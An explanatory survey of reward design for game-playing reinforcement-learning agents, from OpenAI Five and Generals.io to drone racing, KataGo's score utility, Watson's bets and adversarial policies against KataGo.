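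For an agent with unlimited time and computing power, the measure of success is an optimal reward. A limited agent may do better with a different reward. In one experiment, a simulated animal was scored on how much time it spent not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The best reward tested also took thirst into account, although thirst didn't affect the score. In principle the animal could have worked out from hunger alone that it needed to drink, but the extra reward helped it learn this within its lifetime.

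This argument makes Sutton and Barto's comparison with taste more precise, but rewards chosen this way lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping. A reward that is best for one agent may be bad for an agent that learns faster or lives longer, and the designer can find out whether it is only by training agents and measuring how well they do.

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to Capture the Flag, played in a version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Two teams try to carry each other's flags home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can also tag opponents. Each agent sees only what a player would see on the screen, and takes thousands of actions before it learns who won.

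The game awards points for events such as capturing a flag. Each agent had its own internal reward, which converted these points into rewards:

rₜ = w(ρₜ)

Here ρₜ represents the points the agent receives at step t, and w determines how much each kind of point is worth to that agent. The DeepMind team trained 30 agents together. Each agent learned by reinforcement learning to increase its internal reward. Meanwhile, the training program compared how often the agents won, replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, and made small random changes to the copies' internal rewards and learning settings.

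Suppose one agent's internal reward, which guides its learning from step to step, is so high for tagging that the agent stops fetching flags. The agent may collect a lot of internal reward, but it will lose matches, so the program will eventually replace both the agent and its internal reward with modified copies from an agent that wins more.

The trained agents beat strong human players. A team of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a team of two people. Two professional game testers practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only 25% of the games. The agents had some physical advantages. They reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and they tagged more accurately. But when the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a level similar to people's, the agents still won more often.

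Jaderberg and colleagues also trained a simpler agent, which learned nothing when rewarded only for winning. When given intermediate rewards that the researchers had tuned by hand, it improved but levelled off below the main agents. These results are good evidence that the simpler agent needed intermediate rewards. They are weaker evidence that evolved rewards are better than hand-tuned ones, because the main agents also had a more advanced memory and trained with a varied population of teammates and opponents.

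Junjie Li and colleagues at Microsoft used results in another way to choose intermediate rewards for Suphx, a program that plays Japanese mahjong (*Suphx*, 2020). Four players compete over several rounds, and their total scores decide the final ranking. The score for each round can be a misleading intermediate reward because good players sometimes give up a round on purpose. For example, a player with a large lead in the last round may let someone in last place win it for few points, because that secures first place overall.

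The researchers trained a neural network on the games of strong human players to predict the final reward from the scores so far. Suphx's reward for a round was the change in this prediction:

reward for round k = Φ(after round k) − Φ(before round k)

Suppose Suphx is in the lead before a round, and the network predicts that its final reward will be 0.6. Suphx loses a few points in the round, but the other players now have fewer rounds left to catch up, so the prediction rises to 0.7. Suphx receives +0.1 for the round, whereas a reward based on the round's score would be negative.

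These rewards have the same form as undiscounted potential-based shaping, except that they replace the final reward instead of adding to it. Over a whole game, they add up to the last prediction minus the first, so they match the true result only if the last prediction is accurate. The network also learned from human games, so its predictions could be wrong in situations that Suphx reached but people rarely did. When the researchers compared simplified versions of Suphx, the one with predicted final rewards still played better than the one with round scores. The full program, which included several other new techniques, ranked above 99.99% of officially ranked players on the online platform Tenhou.

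### Learning the shaping during training

More recent methods try to learn the intermediate rewards while the agent trains, without human games or hand-tuned weights. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own value estimates as the potential. The agent plans by predicting the rewards of possible action sequences. If only success earns a reward, the agent correctly predicts 0 for almost every sequence that stops short of the goal, so it has little basis for choosing between them. With the potential added, sequences that lead somewhere more promising get a higher predicted reward.

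Early in training, the value estimates may be almost as uninformative as the rewards because successes are rare. SLOPE therefore gives extra weight to high returns, which makes its estimates deliberately optimistic. It did better than leading alternatives on more than 30 tasks, most of them involving robots. It also uses demonstrations to speed up training, which helps the agent reach its first success.

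The potential keeps changing as SLOPE learns. Li and colleagues prove that each version, while held fixed, leaves the best policies unchanged. This protects the goal at each stage but doesn't ensure faster learning, because an inaccurate value estimate still guides the agent poorly.

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) describes a method for learning intermediate rewards for several agents at once. The method compares pairs of complete attempts at a task and trains a neural network to give a higher total reward to the attempt that scored higher under the original sparse reward. The agents then train on the network's rewards, and their new attempts provide more comparisons. The paper also describes a related 2025 method by Bui and colleagues that learns rewards for teams of agents by comparing final outcomes.

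Abboud and Gal prove that if the learned reward ranks all possible attempts exactly as the original does, each agent's best policies against fixed opponents stay the same, and so do the equilibria. This condition is very strict in a game with only three possible results. Because the original reward treats all wins as equal, the learned reward must give every win the same total and can only change how that total is spread over the moves. A neural network trained on a sample of games is unlikely to meet this condition exactly.

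The proof also assumes that the game involves no chance. In a game with chance, new rewards can change the agent's best choice even if they rank results correctly. For example, rewards of 1, 0.9 and −1 for a win, a draw and a loss rank results in the same order as the original 1, 0 and −1. But suppose an agent can take a guaranteed draw or play on with a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing. Playing on is worth 0.8 on average under either set of rewards, so the agent should play on if a draw is worth 0 but take the draw if it is worth 0.9.

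Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on agents finding paths through a grid. These agents needed fewer attempts to learn than agents trained without shaping, but learning the reward and the policy together caused a problem. When the agents explored too little, the network was trained mostly on the same few kinds of behaviour and began to reward agents for going back and forth. The agents then did so more often, which gave the network more of the same examples. More exploration reduced the problem and made training more stable.

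## Which reward has trained stronger players?

Intermediate rewards can speed up learning, but an agent that learns faster at first may not end up stronger. The best test is to train two agents with the same network, learning method and amount of practice, rewarding one only for winning and giving the other intermediate rewards as well. Few teams have done this, because training a single strong agent can take weeks or months of computing, and a team whose reward already works has little reason to train a second agent with a reward that may not. Most of the evidence comes from small side experiments, or from agents that differ in more than their rewards.

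Researchers usually compare agents with a rating system, which estimates playing strength from game results. In the Elo system, a player rated 100 points above its opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 200 points above should score about 76%. The TrueSkill system also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Ratings are only meaningful relative to others in the same pool of players, so ratings from different experiments can't be compared.

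### OpenAI's Dota 2 agents

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls a hero, a character who becomes stronger by collecting gold and experience, and a team wins by destroying a structure in the opposing base. OpenAI Five controlled a whole team with five copies of one neural network. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each copy chose around 20,000 actions in that time. OpenAI Five learned mainly by self-play over ten months, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0.

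Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list more than twenty events that earned a reward or a penalty. These are some of them:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Gaining a point of experience | 0.002 |
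| Dying | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |

Killing an enemy helps a team win, but the designers penalized it because the gold and experience from a kill already earn reward. Suppose a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience. These earn 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, which the designers considered too much, and the penalty reduces the total to 1.6. They made a similar deduction for landing the final blow on one of the game's computer-controlled soldiers. When rewards overlap like this, a designer has to work out what the others already cover before setting any one of them.

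The listed reward for a barracks is also larger than the one for a win, but the designers multiplied every reward except the one for the result by a factor that shrank as the game went on. It fell to 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.36 after twenty and about 0.13 after forty, when a barracks is worth about 0.78 and a win is still worth 5. They did this because heroes become so powerful late in a game that the rewards from that stage would otherwise have outweighed those from the beginning.

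Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but note that its guarantee doesn't apply. For example, a hero that lost its gold kept the reward for having gained it. The team drew up the list of rewards at the start of the project from its knowledge of the game and made only minor changes afterwards.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed the intermediate rewards and trained an agent only to win. To their surprise, it learned to play fairly well. On their TrueSkill scale, where a gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins roughly 80% of games, the ratings were:

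| Player | TrueSkill |
|---|---|
| Random play | 0 |
| Scripted bot that beats beginners but not amateurs | about 105 |
| Small agent rewarded only for winning | 155 |
| Version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions | 254 |

The 99-point gap between the last two is a poor measure of what the intermediate rewards contributed, because the champion version had vastly more training. A small agent that received the usual rewards is a better comparison, and it needed far less experience to reach the same level.

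Even those two small runs differed in how they discounted future rewards. With the usual discount factor of about 0.9993, a win 20,000 steps away is worth less than a millionth of its full value. That hardly matters to an agent that earns something every few seconds, but an agent rewarded only for winning would have almost nothing to aim for at the start of the game. The researchers therefore used 0.99996 for the win-only run, which leaves about 45% of the value. This was sensible, but it means the experiment changed both the reward and the discount factor.

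The researchers watched the win-only agent play and thought it was weak in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights later in the game. This fits the way value estimates spread back from the end of a game, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

OpenAI had run a similar experiment on the simpler one-against-one version of Dota 2, and its agent beat several leading professionals in August 2017. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the agent received rewards for winning and for basic measures such as health and final blows. The team separately trained one opening manoeuvre, creep blocking, in which a hero gets in the way of its own soldiers to slow them down.

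In a post about OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) reported that a one-against-one agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and made little progress for part of the run. It still reached a TrueSkill of 70, which OpenAI describes as the level of semi-professional players, while the best one-against-one agent reached 90. The team had spent months improving the best agent in many ways, so the reward may explain only part of the 20-point difference.

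The same post gives two smaller pieces of evidence about intermediate rewards. A two-against-two agent learned creep blocking without any reward for it while the team member training it was on holiday. The team also found a bug that had heavily penalised heroes for reaching level 25. The agent with this bug had already beaten amateur teams, so its results alone could not have revealed the error.

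### Generals.io with and without shaping

In the browser game Generals.io, two players build up armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only their own territory and the squares next to it, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and soldiers. Land produces soldiers, so a small early lead can grow.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained an agent for this game to imitate strong human players, using 16,320 recorded games. The agent then improved through self-play for 36 hours on a single GPU, with potential-based rewards. The potential was higher when the agent had more land, soldiers and castles than its opponent. Castles are squares that take many soldiers to capture but produce soldiers steadily.

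The researchers also trained a version without the shaping. It quickly settled on gathering a large army and attacking, an aggressive style that experienced players could fend off. The shaped version built up its resources and took fewer risks, and it won 71.9% of the 2,000 games between the two.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so both agents had the same goal, but the unshaped one found a worse way to reach it in the time available. The size of the advantage also depends on how it is measured. Against the agent that had only imitated people, the shaped version won 73.6% of games and the unshaped version 68.8%, a difference of less than five percentage points. The shaped version may have been particularly good at punishing reckless attacks. Straka and Schmid also added improvements to the agent's training one after another, so the shaped version may have benefited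 from additional training.

A year later, Straka, Lisý and Schmid dropped both the human games and the shaping in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their new agent started with random weights and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a game reached 2,048 turns, both players got 0.

At first this reward was almost impossible to reach, even in self-play. The two bases in a normal game are at least 17 steps apart, and two beginners moving at random seldom stumble on either of them. The researchers therefore started with the bases close together and moved them apart in five stages:

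| Stage | Distance between the bases, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2–6 |
| 2 | 4–8 |
| 3 | 6–13 |
| 4 | 11–17 |
| 5 | 17–28 |

The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that played at random. This standard was low, but it ensured that the agent could find and capture a base at the current distance. Self-play could then teach it to do so against a competent opponent. The stages changed where the games began but not the reward, and the last stage was the normal game.

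After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent was better than any human player. It played on the game's public site for two months in 2026, where it won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly tables. By 20 September, it had won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the community regards as the best of all time, and had won 32 and lost 18 against another leading player. It also won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 agent and lost the other because of a connection failure.

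The new agent's success shows that rewarding an agent only for winning can produce superhuman play in this game. The 22–1 score is much weaker evidence that shaping held the old agent back, because the new agent also had nearly nineteen times as many GPU-hours of self-play, a different kind of network and a far faster simulator.

Straka and colleagues tested the effect of shaping separately with eight smaller agents. Four received only the reward for the result, and the other four also received potential-based rewards. All eight used the same network design, learning method and staged distances. The potential was:

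Φ(s) = 0.3 × clip(log(a/a′)/log 1.6) + 0.3 × clip(log(l/l′)/log 1.3)

Here a and l are the agent's totals of soldiers and land, a′ and l′ are its opponent's, and clip keeps each part between −1 and 1. An agent with 20% more soldiers and 10% more land than its opponent has a potential of about 0.23. The researchers set the potential to 0 at the end of the game, as the theory requires.

| Training time | Average Elo lead of the shaped agents | Games they won against unshaped agents |
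|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | about 150 | 75% |
| 48 hours | about 90 | 65% |

On average, the shaped agents were slightly behind at the very beginning, then moved ahead, and then lost part of their lead. The researchers had paired runs that began from the same random settings. At 48 hours, the agents in two pairs were nearly level, with differences of 2 Elo and 1 Elo, but in the other two pairs the shaped agent was still ahead by 152 and 219 Elo.

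This is a much cleaner test than the one from 2025, because only the reward differed. It suggests that shaping gave agents a head start that some of those trained without it could make up with more practice. Four runs per reward are too few to establish how often that happens. The full-scale agent trained on about ten times as much experience as these small ones, and Straka and colleagues expect the benefit of shaping to shrink further with that much training, but they have not tested this.

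### Racing drones with and without an opponent

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, studied the effects of reward and competition together. They trained small drones in simulation to fly through a series of gates, and later raced real ones. There were four training conditions:

- The drone trained alone and earned reward for moving closer to the next gate.
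- The drone trained alone and earned reward for passing gates and completing laps.
- The drone trained against an opponent and earned reward for moving closer to the next gate and for overtaking.
- The drone trained against an opponent and earned reward for passing gates and completing laps, with more for being ahead.

Pasumarti and colleagues describe the last condition as rewarding the drones for winning, but it also rewarded them for passing gates. A drone earned 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind its opponent, and 50 for completing a lap first. It lost reward for crashing and for turning abruptly. On a six-gate track, ignoring penalties, a drone that led throughout a lap earned 60 + 50 = 110, while one that trailed throughout earned 30. The reward was sparse and strongly favoured the leader, but even a drone that lost every race could learn from it to fly through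 gates.

The first two conditions show how well each reward worked without an opponent. The researchers used a figure-of-eight track and a more complex one, each with and without obstacles, and gave every drone 50 attempts to fly three laps.

| Track | Progress reward: attempts completed | Progress reward: lap time | Gate reward: attempts completed | Gate reward: lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100% | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s |
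| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% | – | 98% | 5.72 s |
| Complex | 98% | 5.68 s | 94% | 6.42 s |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | – | 0% | 10.08 s |

The progress reward produced faster drones on the open tracks, but its drones did not finish a single lap on either track with obstacles. Drones trained with the gate reward never finished three laps in a row on the hardest track, but they did finish a few laps, which is why it has a lap time.

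The obstacles forced a drone to move away from the next gate before reaching it, and Pasumarti and colleagues blame the progress reward for discouraging this. The reward at each step was the reduction in distance to the gate. Suppose the gate is 5 metres away, and the drone has to back off to 6 metres to get around an obstacle. It loses 1 and then gains 6, for a total of 5, the same as if it had flown straight there. Without discounting, the detour doesn't reduce the total reward, but it is hard to discover because a beginner that tries the first part loses reward immediately, while one that flies straight at the gate keeps gaining reward until it hits the obstacle.

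The researchers then raced the drones against each other in simulation, running 50 races for each pair of training methods on each track. Drones from the fourth condition, which combined competition with the gate and lap reward, won 91.17% of their races on average. They also beat the solo progress drones on the tracks where those drones performed best, winning all 50 races on the open figure-of-eight track and 42 of 50 on the open complex track.

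The second and fourth conditions differed only in whether the drone had an opponent during training, which made a large difference. Drones trained alone with the gate reward were slower than those trained with the progress reward on both open tracks, and they couldn't complete the complex track with obstacles. A drone that flies alone has less incentive to fly fast, because no opponent can take the lead. Drones trained with the same reward against an opponent flew fast, blocked their rivals and coped with the obstacles. They also slowed down when it was safe. In one comparison, a drone averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent and 5.3 after the opponent had crashed.

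Drones from the third condition still failed around obstacles even though they had trained against an opponent, and they often did worse than drones that had trained alone with the progress reward. The researchers suspect that the rewards for progress and overtaking were difficult to balance.

The results from real flights are less clear, partly because each pair of methods met in only three races per track. On the figure-of-eight track, the drones from the fourth condition did better than the solo progress drones in their races against each other, but both had the same average win rate across all opponents. This was because the fourth-condition drones drew three races against the weaker drones from the third condition. They had trained against a single capable opponent, which had not prepared them for the weaker drones' erratic flying, and it led them to crash, twice when they were clearly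 ahead.

### Games that needed more than a win

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) built *FightLadder*, a testing platform with five fighting games, including *Street Fighter II*. They first rewarded agents only for the result of each round, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but agents trained with standard learning methods did not learn to play well. They then rewarded agents for the damage they inflicted and penalised them for the damage they took, with a bonus for winning and a penalty for losing.

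In a fighting game, damage is closely tied to the result, because a fighter who runs out of health loses. Li and colleagues note, however, that users can make an agent more or less aggressive by changing the reward's weights for damage inflicted and damage taken. The agents had to learn from images of the screen, and the researchers gave them ready-made versions of each character's special moves because the button sequences were hard to discover. A reward for winning might have worked with more training, but the experiments don't show whether it would.

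In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) used a shaped reward from the start for a small strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. An agent received 10 for winning and −10 for losing. It also received 4 for each combat unit it produced and 1 for each attack, each worker produced and each load of resources gathered. An agent that produced five combat units and lost therefore received at least 20 − 10 = 10, as much as for a win alone.

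Agents trained on the shaped reward learned to play, and the best one won 91% of its games against a set of 13 existing programs after about 60 hours of training on one GPU. But the total reward an agent collected did not reliably indicate how well it played. When Huang and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, the agents usually collected similar amounts of shaped reward, but their win-loss records could differ drastically. One type of agent consistently earned more reward than another by producing more units and gathering resources more efficiently, yet won about as often. The researchers therefore had to choose their best agents by counting wins. They did not train an agent on wins alone, so the experiment does not show that doing so would have produced stronger players.

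The football simulation Google Research Football offers one reward for goals and another that adds a bonus for reaching zones near the opponent's goal. Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), who built it, found that the bonus greatly sped up two of the three learning methods they tried and made little difference to the third. An agent that scored without visiting every zone still received the remaining bonuses, so it had no reason to dribble through the zones when it could shoot from a distance.

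Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained DeepMind's AlphaStar to play the strategy game *StarCraft II*. They rewarded it for the result of the game and added intermediate rewards for following build orders, the sequences in which players construct buildings and units, from human games. The intermediate rewards encouraged the agent to keep practising a variety of human openings, when self-play alone might have led it to settle on a few. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level, but it also learned by imitating human games, and according to Huang and colleagues its training occupied 3,072 specialised processor cores for 44 days, so its final strength can't be credited to any one of these factors.

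*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) compares sparse and dense rewards for language models learning to choose chess moves. The models earned the sparse reward only for finding the best move in a position. For the dense reward, a separate network already trained on chess scored each move the model chose, so a good second-best move still earned some reward. The dense reward often worked better, but all the models stopped improving far below expert level. The researchers attribute this to the models' limited understanding of chess before this training began. Both rewards were for single moves, so the study doesn't show how the models would have done with a reward for winning whole games.

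### Why the results differ

Computing power explains some of the disagreement. The one-against-one Dota agent learned about ten times more slowly when rewarded only for winning. In Generals.io, half of the win-only agents had caught up with those given intermediate rewards after a second day of training. Experiments that stop early therefore tend to favour intermediate rewards, and for a team with one GPU and a few days, those early results may be the ones that matter. A team with much more computing power has less to gain from intermediate rewards and still has to design them well.

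It is harder to say whether an agent rewarded only for winning would eventually overtake one trained with shaped rewards. With potential-based shaping, there is no particular reason to expect this, since both agents have the same best policy. It is more plausible with rewards such as OpenAI Five's, which could favour something other than the best way to win, but nobody has tested this by training OpenAI Five on wins alone for ten months.

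Competition can keep a sparse reward informative, as long as somebody wins. It worked well for the drones, which also had gates to guide them, but in Generals.io the researchers had to move the bases closer together to get self-play started. In Street Fighter, rounds are short and have a time limit, but the agents still learned too little from the reward for winning, since frequent results don't help much if an agent can't work out which of its actions produced them.

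How well an intermediate reward tracks progress matters at least as much as how often the agent receives it. Land and soldiers are good signs of progress in Generals.io, because land produces soldiers and soldiers capture bases. Distance to the next gate was a good sign of a drone's progress only when nothing stood in the way. Tests on open tracks would have led a designer to prefer the progress reward to the gate reward, but the progress reward was not the better choice when the same figure-of-eight track had two obstacles on it.

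A more decisive comparison would take much more compute. Training the eight small Generals.io agents took 382 GPU-hours in total, while training the superhuman agent took 672. Repeating the experiment with eight agents trained for that long would take nearly 5,400 GPU-hours, and Generals.io takes little compute to simulate compared with Dota 2 or *StarCraft II*.

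## What does a reward for winning leave out?

Win rates are a natural measure for comparing game-playing agents, but they count narrow, slow and unfair wins the same as any other. They also depend on who the opponents are. A designer can add some of the missing information to the reward by describing the goal more fully. The rest depends on the agent's opponents or partners in training.

### Winning by more

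Players count points at the end of a game of Go. The second player typically gets 7.5 extra points, so there are no draws and the smallest possible margin is half a point. Suppose one move gives an agent a 99% chance of winning by half a point, and another gives it a 97% chance of winning by twenty. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the moves have expected rewards of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so the agent chooses the first.

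Choosing the move most likely to win is right for a player who only wants to win, provided the probabilities are accurate. But when an agent is far ahead, most reasonable moves leave it almost certain to win, and the reward gives it no reason to pick the ones that keep its lead. In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) report that programs trained with AlphaZero's method often make clearly inferior moves once victory seems assured. They call these slack moves, and report that a program occasionally loses its lead and then the game.

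A perfect player could safely make slack moves because it would know exactly how many points it could give up. A program has only estimates. Suppose it estimates that it leads by 15.5 points and gives up 2 points on each of six moves, which leaves an estimated lead of 3.5. If it has overestimated a group of stones by 4 points, it loses by half a point. Without the slack moves, it would have won by 11.5.

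David Wu dealt with this in KataGo by adding a term for the score. As Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains, KataGo's search looks for moves that maximise the average of:

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is KataGo's final margin in points, and sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The board's width, b, is 19 at full size. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 after that. Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin its network currently predicts.

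With c at 0.4, one extra point near the predicted margin adds about 0.013, as much as raising the chance of winning by two-thirds of a percentage point. The curve flattens further from that margin, so KataGo gains little by gambling on an unlikely but enormous gain in points. Resetting x₀ keeps the steep part of the curve near the predicted margin. If x₀ stayed at 0 while KataGo was 60 points ahead, another point would add only about 0.001.

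The score term can lead KataGo to choose a move that is less likely to win. If the predicted margin is 10 points and any losses are by half a point, the 99% move above is worth about 0.86 with the score term included, and the 97% move about 1.06, so KataGo would choose the 97% move. In principle, the score term could outweigh a difference of up to 40 percentage points in the chance of winning, but only for an extreme change in the margin.

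Wu accepted this tradeoff because he wanted KataGo to be more useful for analysing human games and playing handicap games. In a handicap game, the stronger player starts so far behind that every move may at first seem to lose, but the score term still gives KataGo a reason to prefer some moves to others. Wu cared about the margin, so including it in the goal was the right fix.

KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. These predictions earn no reward, but they help with credit assignment. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show where the mistake was, but the errors in its ownership predictions do, because they are all in that corner. Wu found that these predictions made learning noticeably more efficient, even after KataGo had become a strong player.

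### Winning sooner

Sutton and Barto give readers an exercise about a robot in a maze. The robot gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting, and after a while it stops getting better at escaping. This is because every successful run has a return of 1, whether it takes 20 steps or 20,000, so the robot gains nothing by escaping faster.

Sutton and Barto mention a common remedy, a reward of −1 for every step before the escape. The fast robot then gets about −20 and the slow one about −20,000. Discounting also works, because it makes a later escape worth less.

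A penalty for each step is riskier in a game that the agent can lose. If a chess agent is penalized 0.01 per move, a loss after 20 moves scores −1 − 0.2 = −1.2, and a draw after 150 moves scores 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. The agent gets a higher reward by losing quickly than by holding out for a draw. The designer can avoid this with a smaller penalty, but has to know roughly how long games will last to choose it.

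Schmidt and colleagues looked for a way to reward quick wins without choosing such a number. They used a small game in which two chess kings start at opposite ends of a board three squares wide and nine long. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far end, and the game is a draw after 180 moves. Agents that received only +1, 0 or −1 for the result often made moves that kept a winning position but delayed the win. Against a perfect opponent, they sometimes reached the move limit and drew.

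The researchers replaced the fixed reward with a ranking. A quick win ranks above a slow one, then come draws, slow losses and quick losses. After each game, the agent's reward is:

r = 2f − 1

where f is the fraction of recent training games that had a worse outcome for the agent's side. A result better than 80% of recent games earns 0.6. The agent began more slowly than one with a hand-tuned reward for quick wins, because at first it had no earlier games for comparison, but it then learned quickly to play well.

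Ranking doesn't entirely remove the trade-off between winning and winning quickly. If half of recent games were wins, the slowest win and the slowest loss would both earn a reward close to 0, so the agent might risk losing to win faster. Schmidt and colleagues also tried a version with a gap between the rewards for wins and losses. That agent learned faster at first but then stopped improving for a while. The designer also had to choose a number again, the size of the gap.

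### What a draw is worth

A reward for the result must also put a value on a draw. Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw d. An agent that can take a certain draw or play on to a win or a loss should play on if its chance of winning, p, satisfies:

p > (1 + d)/2

| Situation | Value of a draw, d | Play on if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| A draw counts as half a win | 0 | 50% |
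| A league gives 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw | −1/3 | 33% |
| Only a win will do | −1 | 0% |
| A draw is enough to win the tournament | 1 | 100% |

Which of these values is right depends on the competition and can change from one round to the next. An agent trained with d = 0 would take too many draws in a league that awards three points for a win, and more training would not fix that unless the reward changed.

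### Watson's bets

IBM's Watson won an exhibition match against human champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Three contestants earn money by answering questions correctly. A few squares on the board hide a Daily Double, where one contestant must bet part of their score before seeing the clue. Sutton and Barto describe how Gerald Tesauro and colleagues taught Watson to choose its bets, using the method from TD-Gammon. Watson estimated its chance of winning the match after each possible bet:

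q(bet) = p × v(score + bet) + (1 − p) × v(score − bet)

Here p is Watson's estimated chance of answering correctly, and v is its learned estimate of the chance of winning with a given score. The estimate v also accounts for the other players' scores and the questions left. The bet with the highest q gives the best chance of winning. But the designers found that always choosing it involved "a frightening amount of risk", because a wrong answer could ruin Watson's chances.

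Watson's developers subtracted a small fraction of the standard deviation of the two outcomes, which measures how far apart they are, and ruled out any bet that would leave Watson's chance of winning below a set limit after a wrong answer.

Suppose p is 0.7, and the designers subtract a tenth of the standard deviation:

| Bet | Chance of winning after a right answer | After a wrong answer | Average | After the deduction |
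|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90% | 30% | 72.0% | 69.3% |
| Small | 76% | 60% | 71.2% | 70.5% |

Watson would make the large bet without the deduction and the small bet with it. Tesauro's team reported that their changes slightly lowered Watson's expected chance of winning but greatly reduced the danger from extreme bets.

If winning were all that mattered and the estimates were exact, these changes could only do harm, since the average already allows for wrong answers. They make more sense if the designers also wanted to avoid a spectacular collapse in a televised match, or didn't fully trust the estimates. Avoiding a collapse is an additional goal and belongs in the reward, but doubts about the estimates are a reason for caution even when winning is the only goal.

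In simulated matches, Watson won 61% of the time with a simple betting rule and 67% with the learned strategy. This was a large gain for a decision that came up only once or twice in most games.

### Fair play

A racing driver can win by pushing a rival off the track if the stewards don't step in. Sony AI faced this problem with Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that beat leading human drivers in the video game *Gran Turismo Sport* in 2021. Its designers rewarded progress around the track and overtaking, but also penalised collisions and unsporting driving. Good racing requires drivers to leave one another room, and the rules don't always settle who is to blame when cars touch.

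These penalties differ from proxy rewards, although both depend on events during the game. A designer rewards captured pieces in chess only because captures usually help the agent win, and should drop that reward if it makes the agent win less often. But a designer who penalises collisions in a race wants fewer of them even if the agent wins less often as a result, because avoiding collisions is part of the aim. Similarly, Sutton and Barto suggest that a robot that collects empty cans might get negative rewards for bumping into things or when somebody yells at it.

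The designer still has to choose the size of the penalty. Suppose a win is worth 1 and any other result 0. An aggressive driver wins 70% of its races and causes two collisions per race on average. A careful one wins 65% and causes one collision every ten races. With a penalty of c per collision, the careful driver earns more if:

0.65 − 0.1c > 0.70 − 2c

This is true when c is above about 0.026. But even with a penalty of 0.1, an agent would hit another car if that raised its chance of winning by more than ten percentage points.

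Disqualifying the offender is a better way to forbid deliberate collisions altogether, because a race won by ramming then counts as a loss. This makes fair driving part of the definition of winning. It works only if the game can distinguish fouls from accidents, which is often the hardest part.

### Which opponents count?

Even a complete description of a good result leaves open whom the agent should beat. The agent's objective is really an average over opponents:

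J(π) = p₁W(π, 1) + p₂W(π, 2) + p₃W(π, 3) + …

Here W(π, 1) is the average result of policy π against the first opponent, p₁ is the share of games against that opponent, and so on.

Changing the mix of opponents can change which policy is best. Suppose policy X wins 60% of its games against ordinary opponents but only 10% against opponents with a strange style. Policy Y wins 58% against the ordinary opponents and 95% against the others. If the agent meets only ordinary opponents in training, X is better. If 5% of its opponents play strangely, Y is better, winning 59.9% of its games to X's 57.5%.

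In self-play, an agent's only opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. Watson's designers avoided this because Watson played so differently from people that games against itself would have led to unusual situations. Its copies would also have been good at the same questions. The designers instead trained it against models of human contestants, built from an archive of nearly 300,000 clues. One of the models represented the ten best players.

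*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, well-designed self-play methods converge to a policy that, if the game is balanced, doesn't lose on average to any opponent. In theory, an agent with enough memory and computing power would therefore be ready even for opponents it had never met, but Go is far too large for any program to reach that point.

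### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

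They then trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
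|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary beats KataGo by exploiting a specific blind spot, though it loses even to amateurs and its training took only about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

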